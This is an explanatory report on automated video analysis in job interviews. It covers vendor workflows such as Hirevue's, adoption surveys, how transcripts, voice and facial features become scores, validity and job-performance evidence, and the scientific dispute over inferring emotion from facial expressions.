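# Automated video analysis in hiring and other services: equality and data protection

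## What automated video analysis is and who uses it

Automated video analysis uses software to turn video of a person into scores, rankings or flags. In hiring, the video shows a job applicant answering interview questions, usually at home in front of a webcam. The software may analyse the applicant's words, voice, face or a combination of these. Employers use it mostly in the early rounds, when applicants far outnumber recruiters. Exam providers, insurers, lenders, border agencies and call centres use related systems.

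### From invitation to decision

The basic format is the asynchronous video interview, in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Hirevue, based in Utah, is one large seller of platforms for these interviews. Its help page for recruiters, *AI scored ranked recommendations*, describes the steps an applicant follows. The applicant gets an email with a link, logs in and sees a page that explains how Hirevue uses AI and asks for consent. Anyone who refuses still answers the same questions, but a recruiter must rate the answers without a machine score. The employer chooses how many attempts to allow, and Hirevue's *Explainability Statement* (2026) recommends one or two retries.

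Once the applicant submits the recording, the software scores it and puts the score on the applicant's card in the recruiter's list. By default, the list shows applicants who have no score and need a manual review first, then the rest from highest score to lowest. The software does not score answers that are too short or whose transcripts it estimates to be less than 70% accurate. A recruiter who opens a card sees an overall score, scores for competencies such as communication, and the video, and can add a star rating.

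How recruiters use the score depends on the employer. Hirevue gives an example with three tiers. The recruiter advances applicants who score 67% or more, and the instruction for this tier does not mention watching the video. For scores from 36 to 66%, the recruiter watches the video and then advances, holds or rejects the applicant. For scores up to 33%, the recruiter watches the video "if volumes are insufficient", and holds or rejects the applicant. An employer with plenty of applicants could therefore rule out someone in the bottom tier before anyone has watched their video. In its *AI Readiness Guide*, Hirevue stresses that the employer sets the thresholds and always makes the final decision. This is consistent with the example, because an employer can decide by setting a threshold and not watching the videos.

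Many applicants never learn which tier they were placed in. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, including a voice AI product, surveyed US job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). Of those who had completed an AI interview, 28% went on to the next round, 13% got a formal rejection and 51% never heard back.

### Stored, scored and live interviews

Some employers use the software only to collect and store video, which a person watches later. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the job interview process*, a toolkit by Jaser, Petrakaki and colleagues from the University of Sussex and the Institute for Employment Studies, calls any AI used this way "passive" because it recommends nothing. The toolkit divides interviews scored by software into "AI-assisted" ones, where a person reads the software's report before deciding, and "AI-led" ones, where the software's assessment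 determines who goes through. The same product can be used either way, depending on how the employer sets it up.

Another type of software, the AI interviewer, asks questions aloud or through an avatar, reacts to the answers and may score them. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 feature from the US association for human resources staff, covers products that work by chat, voice or video. Joveo's product asks follow-up questions, rephrases confusing ones and can switch languages mid-conversation. Tenzo AI recommends a voice-only phone screen for nurses, machinists and truck drivers, because a busy nurse is more likely to take a call than to click through to a video screen. Realistic avatars have caught on less than some observers expected. When Tenzo tried them, candidate satisfaction fell and costs were much higher.

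Sellers also differ in which signals they score. Hirevue says that it scores recorded interviews only on the transcript, and that its separate AI Interviewer product can also rate the fluency and pronunciation of spoken English. It dropped facial analysis in 2020, as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reported. *Asynchronous video interview assessment tool*, a later UK guide by the Recruitment and Employment Confederation and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, says that AI and facial analysis are used in "the majority of cases". The guide cites no count for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with a seller of Hirevue's size having already stopped using facial analysis.

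### Sellers, buyers and numbers

In text with a 2022 copyright line, Hirevue reports more than 26 million video interviews and 5 million AI-based assessments for over 700 customers. The assessments include online games, so software can have scored at most about a fifth of those interviews. The rest were presumably meant for people to watch. A later Hirevue page, *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring*, reports over 70 million interviews in total.

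Buyers tend to be organisations that hire in bulk. SHRM found adoption strongest in frontline, campus and early-career recruitment, and quotes an analyst at the research firm Kyle & Co who estimates that 95% of those buying an AI interviewer are first-time buyers. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) names customers including Mitsubishi UFJ Trust and Banking, which uses AI video assessments to screen graduates, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which replaced manual phone screens with automation, for a claimed saving of over $667,000 a year. Universities also buy these tools. The University of Colorado Boulder's *What is HireVue and How Does it Help us to Hire You?* (2024) tells applicants that the university uses HireVue at the start of a search to make hiring more equitable and to hear from more people.

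It is harder to say how common automated video analysis is, because vendors ran most of the 2026 surveys and the questions rarely separate video from other formats. In Greenhouse's May survey, 63% of 1,200 US job seekers had been interviewed by an AI at some point, up 13 percentage points in six months. The Irish figure from the same research was 36%, according to Irish Tech News' *AI interviews in Ireland are failing candidates*. In October, Greenhouse surveyed 2,832 job seekers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Australia and Germany, and 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). That 48% includes live conversations with an AI and written or chat questions as well as recorded video scored by AI, so the share who had experienced scored video is lower, probably much lower.

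Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the same five countries. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% already use structured AI interviews, and 73% do or plan to within a year. The CIPD, the UK professional body for human resources, found that 44% of organisations use AI anywhere in recruitment, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026). The figure in its 2024 survey was 31%, as cited in Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*. It would be odd for AI interviews to be more common than AI in recruitment as a whole, so I would treat 52% as a high estimate, though different countries and samples may explain part of the gap.

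Recruiters' trust in AI depends on what they are asked. In a Hirevue survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers, 77% used AI weekly or daily but only 41% trusted AI systems overall. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% of over 500 HR professionals surveyed by BambooHR, another software vendor, would trust AI to conduct an interview on its own. Eight in ten of those surveyed had found biases or other problems in the language models they work with. The Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment* found that humans ran 94 to 100% of in-person interviews, group tasks and similar exercises in the later rounds of graduate hiring.

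### How applicants react

In Greenhouse's May survey, 38% of US job seekers had walked away from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. The most common trigger, at 33%, was recorded video scored by AI with no human present. Seventy per cent said nobody had clearly told them in advance that AI would evaluate them. Yet in the October survey, between 68 and 71% of those who had tried each format, including scored video, said it let them show their skills well, compared with 76% for their latest human interview. Both results can be right because people who walk away from a format do not go on to rate it.

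Surveys that ask people to imagine an AI interview find less favourable views of it. Careerminds, a careers company, surveyed 1,000 full-time workers in the UK, and The Global Recruiter reports that 69.1% were uneasy about an AI first interview. That total consists of 33.4% who would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, 11.2% who would withdraw, and 24.5% who said it would depend on the role or salary. Some of the dislike may be about video itself. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reports a YouGov poll in which 64% of Britons rejected AI filtering of applications and 70% preferred a face-to-face interview to a video call.

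The vendor Hirevue reports that 80% of candidates enjoyed the experience and 89% felt it respected their time, based on feedback from more than 174 million people. Its older *Explainability Statement* gives the same percentages for 1.5 million people. The company appears to have updated the number of people but kept the old results, so the larger number doesn't make the percentages more reliable.

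Several students told Jaser and colleagues during the pandemic that they had held a fixed gaze, kept their hands still and spoken in a monotone in video interviews because they believed the software would rate this well. Some assumed it used face recognition when it did not. Alina, a graduate from Romania, froze at each small mistake in her English. After more than ten failed video interviews, she got a job through a face-to-face one. These few accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, but they do show that applicants can behave differently when they don't know what the software scores.

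Experiments can separate the interviewer's effect from the applicant's expectations. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, though applicants rated it less natural and glitches disrupted about 7% of its interviews. This is the best evidence in the tools' favour, but the study did not test video or scoring by software. It covered voice interviews for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

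In a smaller experiment that did use video, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026, *Skin-Deep Bias*) had 215 people in the UK, Germany and the US talk to a photorealistic avatar about an imaginary customer support job. The avatar was black or white and male or female, and matched the participant on race and gender, only one of them, or neither. It asked four questions and could follow up on short answers. Every participant then watched their avatar deliver a rejection that the researchers had fixed in advance.

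Trust, measured before the rejection, averaged about 5.5 out of 7 whether or not the avatar matched the participant. Afterwards, participants whose avatar was of another race agreed more that their ethnicity had affected their treatment (2.19 against 1.82 on a five-point scale). Participants rated the fairness of the outcome at 2.90 when neither race nor gender matched and 2.92 when both did, but at 2.64 when only gender matched and 2.62 when only race did. The researchers had not expected partial matches to be rated least fair. The effects are small, each explaining about 2% of the variation, and the study tested around a dozen outcomes, so the partial-match result in particular needs repeating. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison. It does establish that people can see bias in an interview whose outcome had nothing to do with them.

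### The case for the tools, and two kinds of concern

Employers' first reason for using automated video analysis is the number of applications they receive. The Institute of Student Employers polled 155 large UK companies, which hired over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, or about 58 applications per hire (*Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back*, Times Higher Education, 2025). No recruiting team can talk to every applicant at that rate. Applicants' use of AI also makes written applications more numerous and less informative. In Greenhouse's November poll, 54% of employers said AI interviews let them evaluate more candidates than they could screen by hand, and 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed.

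The other main argument is consistency. A human interviewer's judgement can shift with the time of day or a personal liking, and Hirevue argues that its software asks everyone the same questions and scores every answer by the same criteria. Applicants can also record at a time that suits their work or caring duties. However, a human interviewer can also work from a fixed list of questions, and recorded video allows flexible timing without automated scoring. The software adds consistent scoring, but the value of this depends on whether the scores are right, because a flawed model applies the same flaw to every applicant. Johnny Campbell, who runs a training company for recruiters, told SHRM that AI spreads broken interviewing more widely rather than fixing it.

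One concern is equality. A protected characteristic is a personal attribute on which the law forbids discrimination, such as age, disability, race, religion or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or test disadvantages a group with such a characteristic and the employer cannot adequately justify it. The closest US concept is disparate impact. The Recruitment and Employment Confederation gives the example of a tool that gives higher scores for looking into the webcam, which may disadvantage an autistic candidate who finds eye contact hard. A reasonable adjustment, called a reasonable accommodation in the US, is a change, such as extra time for an applicant with a stammer, that an employer must make so that a disabled person is not disadvantaged.

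The other is data protection. After a recorded interview, the employer and the vendor hold a recording of the person's face, voice and answers, and the vendor may want to train its models on it. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, so it includes the recording, the transcript and the score. Biometric data is data derived from a person's body or behaviour, such as the face or voice. Each law defines it differently, and an ordinary video file does not always count.

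## How a recorded answer becomes a score

The score on an applicant's card is a prediction. The software takes hundreds or thousands of measurements of the recorded answer, and a statistical model uses them to estimate something about the applicant, usually the rating a trained person would have given. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes a research system that uses words, voice and face, so it can illustrate every step in the process. Commercial products may skip some of these steps.

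### From recording to features

The software first separates the sound from the image. Automatic speech recognition then converts the speech into a written transcript, and any mistakes it makes carry over into everything computed from the words. The software computes features from each of the transcript, the sound and the image. Features are numbers such as speaking rate, pitch or how far the lip corners rise.

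To get features from the text, Hickman and colleagues removed numbers, punctuation and very common words, and cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "creative" became "creativ". They counted each word and two-word phrase, ignoring any that appeared in fewer than 2% of interviews. They counted a word after "not" or "never" separately, so "not happy" did not add to the total for "happy". They also counted words in about 70 dictionary categories, such as anxiety or agreement, and recorded the length of the answer and the share of words with more than six letters.

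For the voice, a program called openSMILE measured pitch, loudness, the length of silent stretches and several kinds of roughness. It did this in 30-second windows that moved forward one second at a time. The researchers summarised each measure by its average, its spread and the shape of its distribution.

For the face, a program called OpenFace tracked the position of the head and 19 action units, each a coded movement of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as lowering the brow. The features included the average strength of each movement, how much it varied, and how closely each pair of movements resembled each other over the video. A smile that involves the eyes therefore produces different numbers from one that involves only the mouth. Hickman and colleagues did not convert the movements into emotions such as fear or joy, because an applicant under stress may be trying to look calm.

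*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes how Hirevue built scores for 15 competencies, such as adaptability and teamwork, using only interview transcripts. Four of the five authors worked for Hirevue. Hirevue left out voice and face partly because applicants may react badly to software that judges their gestures, and partly because of evidence that nonverbal features can widen differences between groups.

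### The scoring formula

Each candidate is now a row of numbers on very different scales. A word count may run to a thousand, while a measure of loudness may stay near one. The software puts them on a common scale by standardising them:

z = (candidate's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how far people typically are from the average, so a z of 1 means one typical distance above it. The simplest scoring model multiplies each standardised feature by a weight and adds up the results:

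score = average rating + (w₁ × z₁) + (w₂ × z₂) + … + (wₙ × zₙ)

The weights come from training. The developer collects interviews that already have a label, meaning the human rating, questionnaire result or job outcome the model learns to predict. The software then looks for the weights that bring the formula's results closest to the labels.

Suppose a candidate, Dana, applies for a sales job, and the model estimates how extraverted an interviewer would rate her on a scale from 1 to 7. The four features below raised the predicted extraversion score in all three of Hickman and colleagues' models that learned from interviewers' ratings, but all the numbers are invented.

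| Feature | Dana | Average | Standard deviation | z | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word count | 1,100 | 900 | 250 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.32 |
| Average loudness | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Loudness peaks per second (speaking rate) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Variation in raising the lip corners | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.2 | 0.15 | −0.18 |

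The contributions add up to 0.29. If the average rating is 4.50, Dana's score is 4.79.

To turn the score into a decision, the employer needs a ranking or a cut-off. Say there are 300 applicants, the employer advances the top 100, and the hundredth-best score is 4.85. Dana misses by 0.06. If the movement of her lip corners had varied as much as the average applicant's, she would have scored 4.97 and gone through. The length of her answer was the only aspect of what she said that affected her score in this small model.

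Real models have far more features, so they risk learning coincidences. Hirevue's teamwork model had 4,154 features but only 1,903 answers to learn from. If two highly rated applicants in such a sample both happened to mention sailing, an unrestricted model could give points for sailing. Liff and colleagues used ridge regression, which counters this by shrinking the weights towards zero. Hickman and colleagues used a related method, the elastic net, which can also remove features altogether. Both teams checked their models on people outside the training data. They trained on nine tenths of the sample, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every tenth.

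An interview normally produces several such scores. For one call centre, Liff and colleagues scored communication on all four answers and averaged the results. They then combined that average with the scores for four other competencies into a single interview score.

### Language models in place of hand-made features

Word counts don't capture context, so "hard" counts the same in "a hard surface" and "a hard decision". Newer systems therefore use a language model to convert the transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of words in their context. Liff and colleagues used a model called RoBERTa, which produced 768 numbers for each answer, and used these alongside the ordinary word features. The score was still a weighted sum, but it became harder to explain because a single number in an embedding has no plain meaning like "spoke quickly".

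A large language model can also do the rating itself. In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first turn the video into a transcript and written descriptions of the voice and visible behaviour. Their system then selects earlier candidates whom people have rated, starting with the one most similar to the new candidate and adding others with contrasting personalities. Three different language models each use these examples and the trait definitions to score the new candidate from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the three.

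An employer that uses a language model with rated examples could change the interview questions without collecting new ratings and training a new model. Shan and colleagues tested this with two sets of interviews that had different questions. Using examples from one set to score the other gave an average squared error 44% lower in one direction and 17% lower in the other than the best method that used no examples. The language models still depend on human judgement, because the examples reflect what earlier raters counted as a high or low score.

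Developers can also give the model a written standard. Hirevue's *Our Science* says that its AI Interviewer ties scores to behavioural anchors, which describe weak, middling and strong answers. On the adaptability scale that Liff and colleagues gave their human raters, a candidate at the bottom reacts negatively to a change, while one at the top treats it as a chance to learn.

Multimodal models take in text, sound and images together. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) trained one to list observations about each video, each with a start and end time. A second, much smaller network weights the observations separately for each quality it scores, and also receives embeddings of the transcript, sound and image. Extracting the observations takes about 15 seconds per video on one graphics processor, and scoring takes a hundredth of a second.

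A recruiter can check the list of observations, which isn't possible with a bare number. Two people compared 870 of the observations with the recordings and found 81% fully supported, 12% partly supported and 7% unsupported. However, the score also depends on embeddings, which nobody can read, so a recruiter who finds the observations convincing has not seen everything behind it. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the system's ranking of candidates matched human raters' ranking, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell from .54 to .44 without the observations, and from .54 to .26 without the embeddings.

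### What the label measures

Interviewers' ratings, self-reported personality and later job performance are different targets. Ratings record the impression a candidate made in one interview. A personality questionnaire records how people see themselves in general, though job applicants have a reason to make themselves look good. Employers ultimately care about job performance, but the data arrive months later and only for the people they hired.

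Interviewers' ratings of personality can differ from interviewees' self-ratings even before any software is involved. In Hickman and colleagues' samples, interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness had an average correlation of only .09 with interviewees' own questionnaire answers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Agreement was highest, at .33, for extraversion, which is easier for others to observe. A model cannot closely match both interviewers' ratings and self-ratings when the two agree so little.

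Most developers train their models to predict human ratings, so the models learn the raters' habits. Hickman and colleagues' conscientiousness models gave higher scores for longer answers and longer words, and lower scores for words such as "yes" and "OK". The researchers thought the features that recurred across their models were relevant to the traits. But long words could equally reflect education or a formal style, and if raters mistake these for conscientiousness, the model will learn the same mistake.

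The human ratings used to train a model can reflect a candidate's face and voice even if the software analyses neither. Hirevue's raters watched the videos, while its model received only the transcripts. If a rater liked someone's manner, they could give a higher rating, which the model would then associate with the words such people tended to use. Hirevue tried to limit this by training its 30 raters to judge observable behaviour against written anchors, and by averaging at least two ratings per answer.

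The choice of label also affects what a vendor means by accuracy. Criteria Corp, another seller of interview software, advertises AI scoring "as accurate as an expert grader". That claim is about matching a grader, who may or may not be good at picking people who will do the job well.

Ratings of different competencies also tend to be correlated. In Hirevue's data, the software's communication score had an average correlation of .74 with its scores for other competencies, but only .66 with human ratings of communication. Liff and colleagues attribute this partly to their raters judging communication at the same time as the other competency. Their language model may also have contributed, because they first tuned it to predict communication ratings. The other competencies overlapped less, and 13 of the 15 scores correlated more strongly with human ratings of the same competency than with the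 software's scores for other competencies.

Scores for different competencies can still overlap when a language model does the scoring. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the four scores were substantially correlated. A scorecard that lists several competencies may therefore contain less separate information than it appears to.

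### How closely the scores match people's ratings

Validity is how well a score measures or predicts what it is claimed to. Hickman and colleagues tested it using mock interviews with 1,073 online workers and students in three samples. They trained separate models on interviewers' ratings and on self-reports, using the same features for both.

The models trained on interviewers' ratings had an average correlation of .40 with those ratings, while the models trained on self-reports had an average correlation of .12 with the self-reports. When the researchers applied each model to the other samples, which had different interview questions, the correlations were .37 and about .08. The software was therefore much better at predicting how interviewers would rate people than how people would rate themselves. This makes sense, because the interviewers and the software both had only the recording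 to go on.

The correlation with interviewers' ratings varied widely between traits. It was .27 for emotional stability and .65 for extraversion, which is higher than the average agreement of .46 between single raters in the sample of online workers. Words accounted for more than half the total weight in the models for every trait except extraversion. Facial and head movements accounted for only 9% in the conscientiousness models.

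A person's score should also stay similar if they are interviewed again. Hickman and colleagues had 99 students repeat an interview after an average of 16 days. For models trained on interviewers' ratings, scores from the two interviews had an average correlation of .50. The highest correlation was .70, for extraversion. Even with a correlation of .70, the typical error in one score is about 0.27 points if predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Dana missed the cut-off by 0.06, so a second attempt on another day could easily have put her above it.

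Changing the training data can affect scores even more. The researchers scored the first interview with one model and the second with a model trained on a different sample. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was .66 for extraversion but only .05 for emotional stability, so the two models were measuring almost unrelated things under the name "emotional stability".

Hirevue's results are stronger. Its transcript-only scores had an average correlation of .66 with trained raters' scores, and scores from two interviews by the same applicant had a correlation of .72. The ratings had a reliability of .66, so the highest correlation any model could be expected to reach was about .81 (the square root of .66). The software therefore captured most of what the raters agreed on. Liff and colleagues suggest that judging one answer at a time against written anchors is easier for a model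 than judging someone's whole personality. They also trained their models on interviews with real applicants, whereas Hickman and colleagues used mock interviews.

Later research has tried to improve the labels. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 3,876 videos from 646 US adults who applied for a fictitious management traineeship. Each person answered two general questions and four that targeted particular traits, and could not re-record an answer. The extraversion question, for example, asked how they usually behave when joining a new team. The participants also completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. At least three psychologists with nine hours of training rated their personality, and at least two professional recruiters rated their competencies and suitability for the job.

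The psychologists' ratings still differed from the participants' own view. For the four targeted traits, correlations between the two ranged from .22 for honesty-humility to .42 for extraversion. The recruiters' ratings were the label closest to a hiring decision but also the least reliable, as recruiters often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement on the exact level of a rating was between .32 and .46, compared with .65 to .82 for the psychologists on the targeted questions.

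Zhang and colleagues also compared how well the two sources of personality scores explained the recruiters' ratings. The psychologists' ratings explained 18 to 27% of the variation, and the questionnaires 3 to 11%. The researchers treat this as evidence that the psychologists' ratings capture something relevant to work. But the psychologists and the recruiters had watched the same recordings, so anyone who came across well could have impressed both.

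Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 130 people, using the psychologists' ratings rather than the self-reports as the values to predict. They reported the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better.

| What the model used | Lowest average error |
| --- | --- |
| Text, sound and image combined | 0.123 |
| Text only | 0.125 |
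| Image only | 0.161 |
| Sound only | 0.190 |

An error of 0.123 means that predictions were typically off by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A model that guessed the average for everyone would also do fairly well if most people received similar ratings. Two quite different image models had identical errors on all four traits, averaging 0.214, most likely because both were guessing the average. The best text model and the best combined model each had an error just over 40% lower than that, and the best sound model's error was about 11% lower. Adding the face and voice to a good text model barely improved its predictions.

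In the test, a standard set of hand-made voice features, closely related to the set Hickman and colleagues used, had an average error of 5.3. Guessing the average does far better than that, so the fault probably lay in how the model was fitted rather than in the features, and the result is best ignored.

E-AVI also predicts ratings. Wang and colleagues tested it on RecruitView, a public set of 2,011 answers from more than 300 people, rated on 12 qualities. Its predictions had a rank correlation of .54 with those ratings, compared with .44 for the best of the other models they trained. Sound and video did help here, as the correlation fell to .44 without text, .46 without sound and .49 without video.

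The second test used interviews with 101 frontline employees at three hotels in southern China, with human resources staff's ratings of each answer as the labels. The rank correlation was .64, and the researchers' uncertainty range was .43 to .71. They held back only a tenth of the participants, about ten people, for testing. The result is encouraging but not reliable enough to apply to other hotels, let alone other industries.

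Both studies give reason for caution about using a general-purpose model to score interviews without training it on rated examples. On RecruitView, GPT-4o's rank correlation was −.42, meaning it tended to rank higher-rated candidates lower, although it reached .33 on the hotel interviews. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.638, about five times that of the best text model. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but an employer would need to test this on its own interviews.

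### Whether the scores predict job performance

The main evidence that scores from video interviews predict job performance comes from Hirevue. Liff and colleagues compared interview scores with job performance for 1,124 people at five US organisations.

| Job | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing spend | 228 | .27 |
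| Sporting goods retailer, call centre | Quality assurance score | 165 | .23 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Customer satisfaction | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance in manufacturing | Supervisor's rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Supervisor's rating | 180 | .23 |

The average correlation was .24, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the differences in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score has about a 58% chance of being an above-average performer, compared with 50% by chance. Liff and colleagues cite an earlier review of 105 results that found a comparable correlation of .32 for structured interviews scored by people, which would give about 60%. On these figures, the software is a little worse than a good human interview, but it costs much less per applicant.

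The true correlation may be stronger than .24. Performance data exist only for people in the job, and employers may already have screened out the weakest candidates, which tends to lower a correlation. Liff and colleagues did not correct for this. But the result may not carry over to engineers or nurses, because four of the five organisations were testing call-centre staff, for whom speaking well is much of the job. The five organisations may also not be typical of Hirevue's hundreds of customers.

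An Amazon study of recorded speech without video found a similar gap. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, the software's scores correlated at .66 to .74 with human scores, but at only .08 to .21 with supervisors' ratings of job performance before statistical correction. Adding the software's scores to the company's existing tests explained a further 2.8% of the variation in supervisors' ratings.

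There is almost no independent evidence on job performance. Hickman and colleagues could compare their predictions only with academic results. In one student sample, predicted extraversion correlated with school grades (.21 and .22), but no predicted trait was clearly related to college grades. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared their predictions only with ratings, even though the hotel staff were already employed and a comparison with their job performance might have been possible.

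In Jabarian and Henkel's voice-interview experiment, people did the scoring, so it does not fill this gap. However, Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, reports that applicants interviewed by AI were also more likely to stay in their jobs.

Liff and colleagues themselves say a study is needed in which human raters judge the same interviews without seeing the software's scores, and researchers compare both sets of scores with how the interviewees later perform. Without such a study, an employer can't tell whether replacing its own raters with the software would make its hiring better or worse.

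## Reading emotion and character from facial expressions

The face is the most disputed signal in a recorded interview. Vendors have claimed that software can read emotions and personality from it, while some scientists say that the face alone reveals neither. Such claims tend to conflate three steps: detecting a movement, inferring an emotion, and inferring a character trait or suitability for a job. Software might detect that a candidate's lip corners have risen, infer that she is pleased, and conclude that she is agreeable and would do well in sales. Even if it detects the movement correctly, both inferences could be wrong.

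Nathan Mondragon, Hirevue's chief psychologist, combined several of these claims when he told The Telegraph that "Facial expressions indicate certain emotions, behaviours and personality traits", according to ITPro's *AI and facial analysis used in job interviews for the "first time"*. Software can also infer traits directly from facial movements, without first identifying an emotion. Hickman and colleagues' models did this, as did the invented model that lowered Dana's extraversion score because her lip corners moved too little. Such a model cannot mislabel an emotion, but its developer still has to show that the movement indicates the trait.

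### Detecting a movement

Action units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system numbers each visible movement. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the lip corners. The codes describe only movement, so someone who records "6 and 12" has noted a smile that involves the eyes without deciding whether the person is happy.

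People need long training to do this coding, and coding a video frame by frame is slow. *AI-Augmented Recruitment Interviews* (Jaworski, Makowski and Pondel, 2026) describes a prototype for job interviews that automates it. A neural network finds 68 points around the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. The software uses these to work out which way the head faces, and fits a three-dimensional model of a face to the video. It then converts changes in the model into action units.

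Software detects facial movements more accurately in images taken under controlled conditions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and emotions, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report that software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time when people posed in good light, facing the camera. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%.

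Even that figure can make the software look better than it is, because most movements are absent from most images. If a movement appears in one image in ten, software that never reports it is right 90% of the time. A measure called F1 avoids this problem by combining the share of reported movements that were real with the share of real movements that the software found. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and was below .65 in the competition.

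Newer software still has trouble with small facial movements. Jaworski and his co-authors compared their video measurements with readings from sensors that record the electrical activity of facial muscles. The video could detect medium and large movements, but very small ones were close to its limit. The researchers also warn that head movements, changing light and dropped frames can spoil the measurements, and all are common when candidates record themselves at home.

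### Inferring an emotion

An expression is useful evidence of an emotion only if people often make it when they feel the emotion and seldom make it when they don't. Barrett and colleagues call these properties reliability and specificity. They looked for both in research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, drawing on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

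The largest analysis in the review combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was .31. People therefore smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else.

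Much less is known about specificity, because few studies report how often people make an expression without feeling the associated emotion. Barrett and colleagues give several examples of expressions with more than one meaning, though.

| Expression | Emotion usually linked to it | Other meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smile that involves the eyes | Happiness | Submission, friendliness, or a deliberate smile |
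| Scowl | Anger | Confusion or concentration |
| Quickly raised eyebrows | Surprise or fear | A greeting, thanks, flirting or "yes" |
| Wide eyes and a gasping mouth | Fear | Anger or a threat, for Maori and Trobriand Islanders |

These other meanings can make most of the software's labels wrong. Suppose software labels every scowl as anger and analyses 1,000 short stretches of interviews, with candidates angry in 100 of them. If they scowl in 22% of the angry stretches and 10% of the others, there will be 22 angry scowls and 90 with another cause, such as thinking hard about a question. About four in five of the anger labels would be wrong. Apart from the 22%, these numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever an emotion is rare and its supposed expression has other common causes.

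Whether people smile can depend more on their situation than on how they feel. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. A candidate alone in front of a webcam has no audience, so she may smile less than she would with an interviewer, even if she feels the same.

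Evidence from other cultures is thinner. When Barrett and colleagues did their review, they found no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotions. Researchers had mostly asked such people to label photographs. In the 1960s, Ekman photographed Fore people in Papua New Guinea and assigned emotions to their expressions. When later researchers showed the pictures to Trobriand Islanders, the islanders chose his labels no more often than chance. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of people in northern Tanzania, also found little evidence that people everywhere read faces the same way.

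Posed expressions fit the standard pattern better than spontaneous ones, so a model trained on posed pictures learns how people think an emotion looks. Even professional actors do not always follow the pattern. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

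Some psychologists think Barrett goes too far. Dacher Keltner of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to one of her earlier newspaper articles that defended the evidence that people across cultures interpret expressions in similar ways. Supporters of this view believe that each emotion has a core expression, which people vary or suppress to suit the occasion. The low figures may also partly reflect poor measurement of emotions. Researchers have no objective test for anger or joy, so they usually rely on what people report or on what a situation ought to make them feel.

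Employers don't need to settle this dispute about where expressions come from. Keltner himself has written, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. Most people would suppress or exaggerate their expressions in an interview, so software can misread them even if every emotion has a core expression.

### Different scores for Black and white faces

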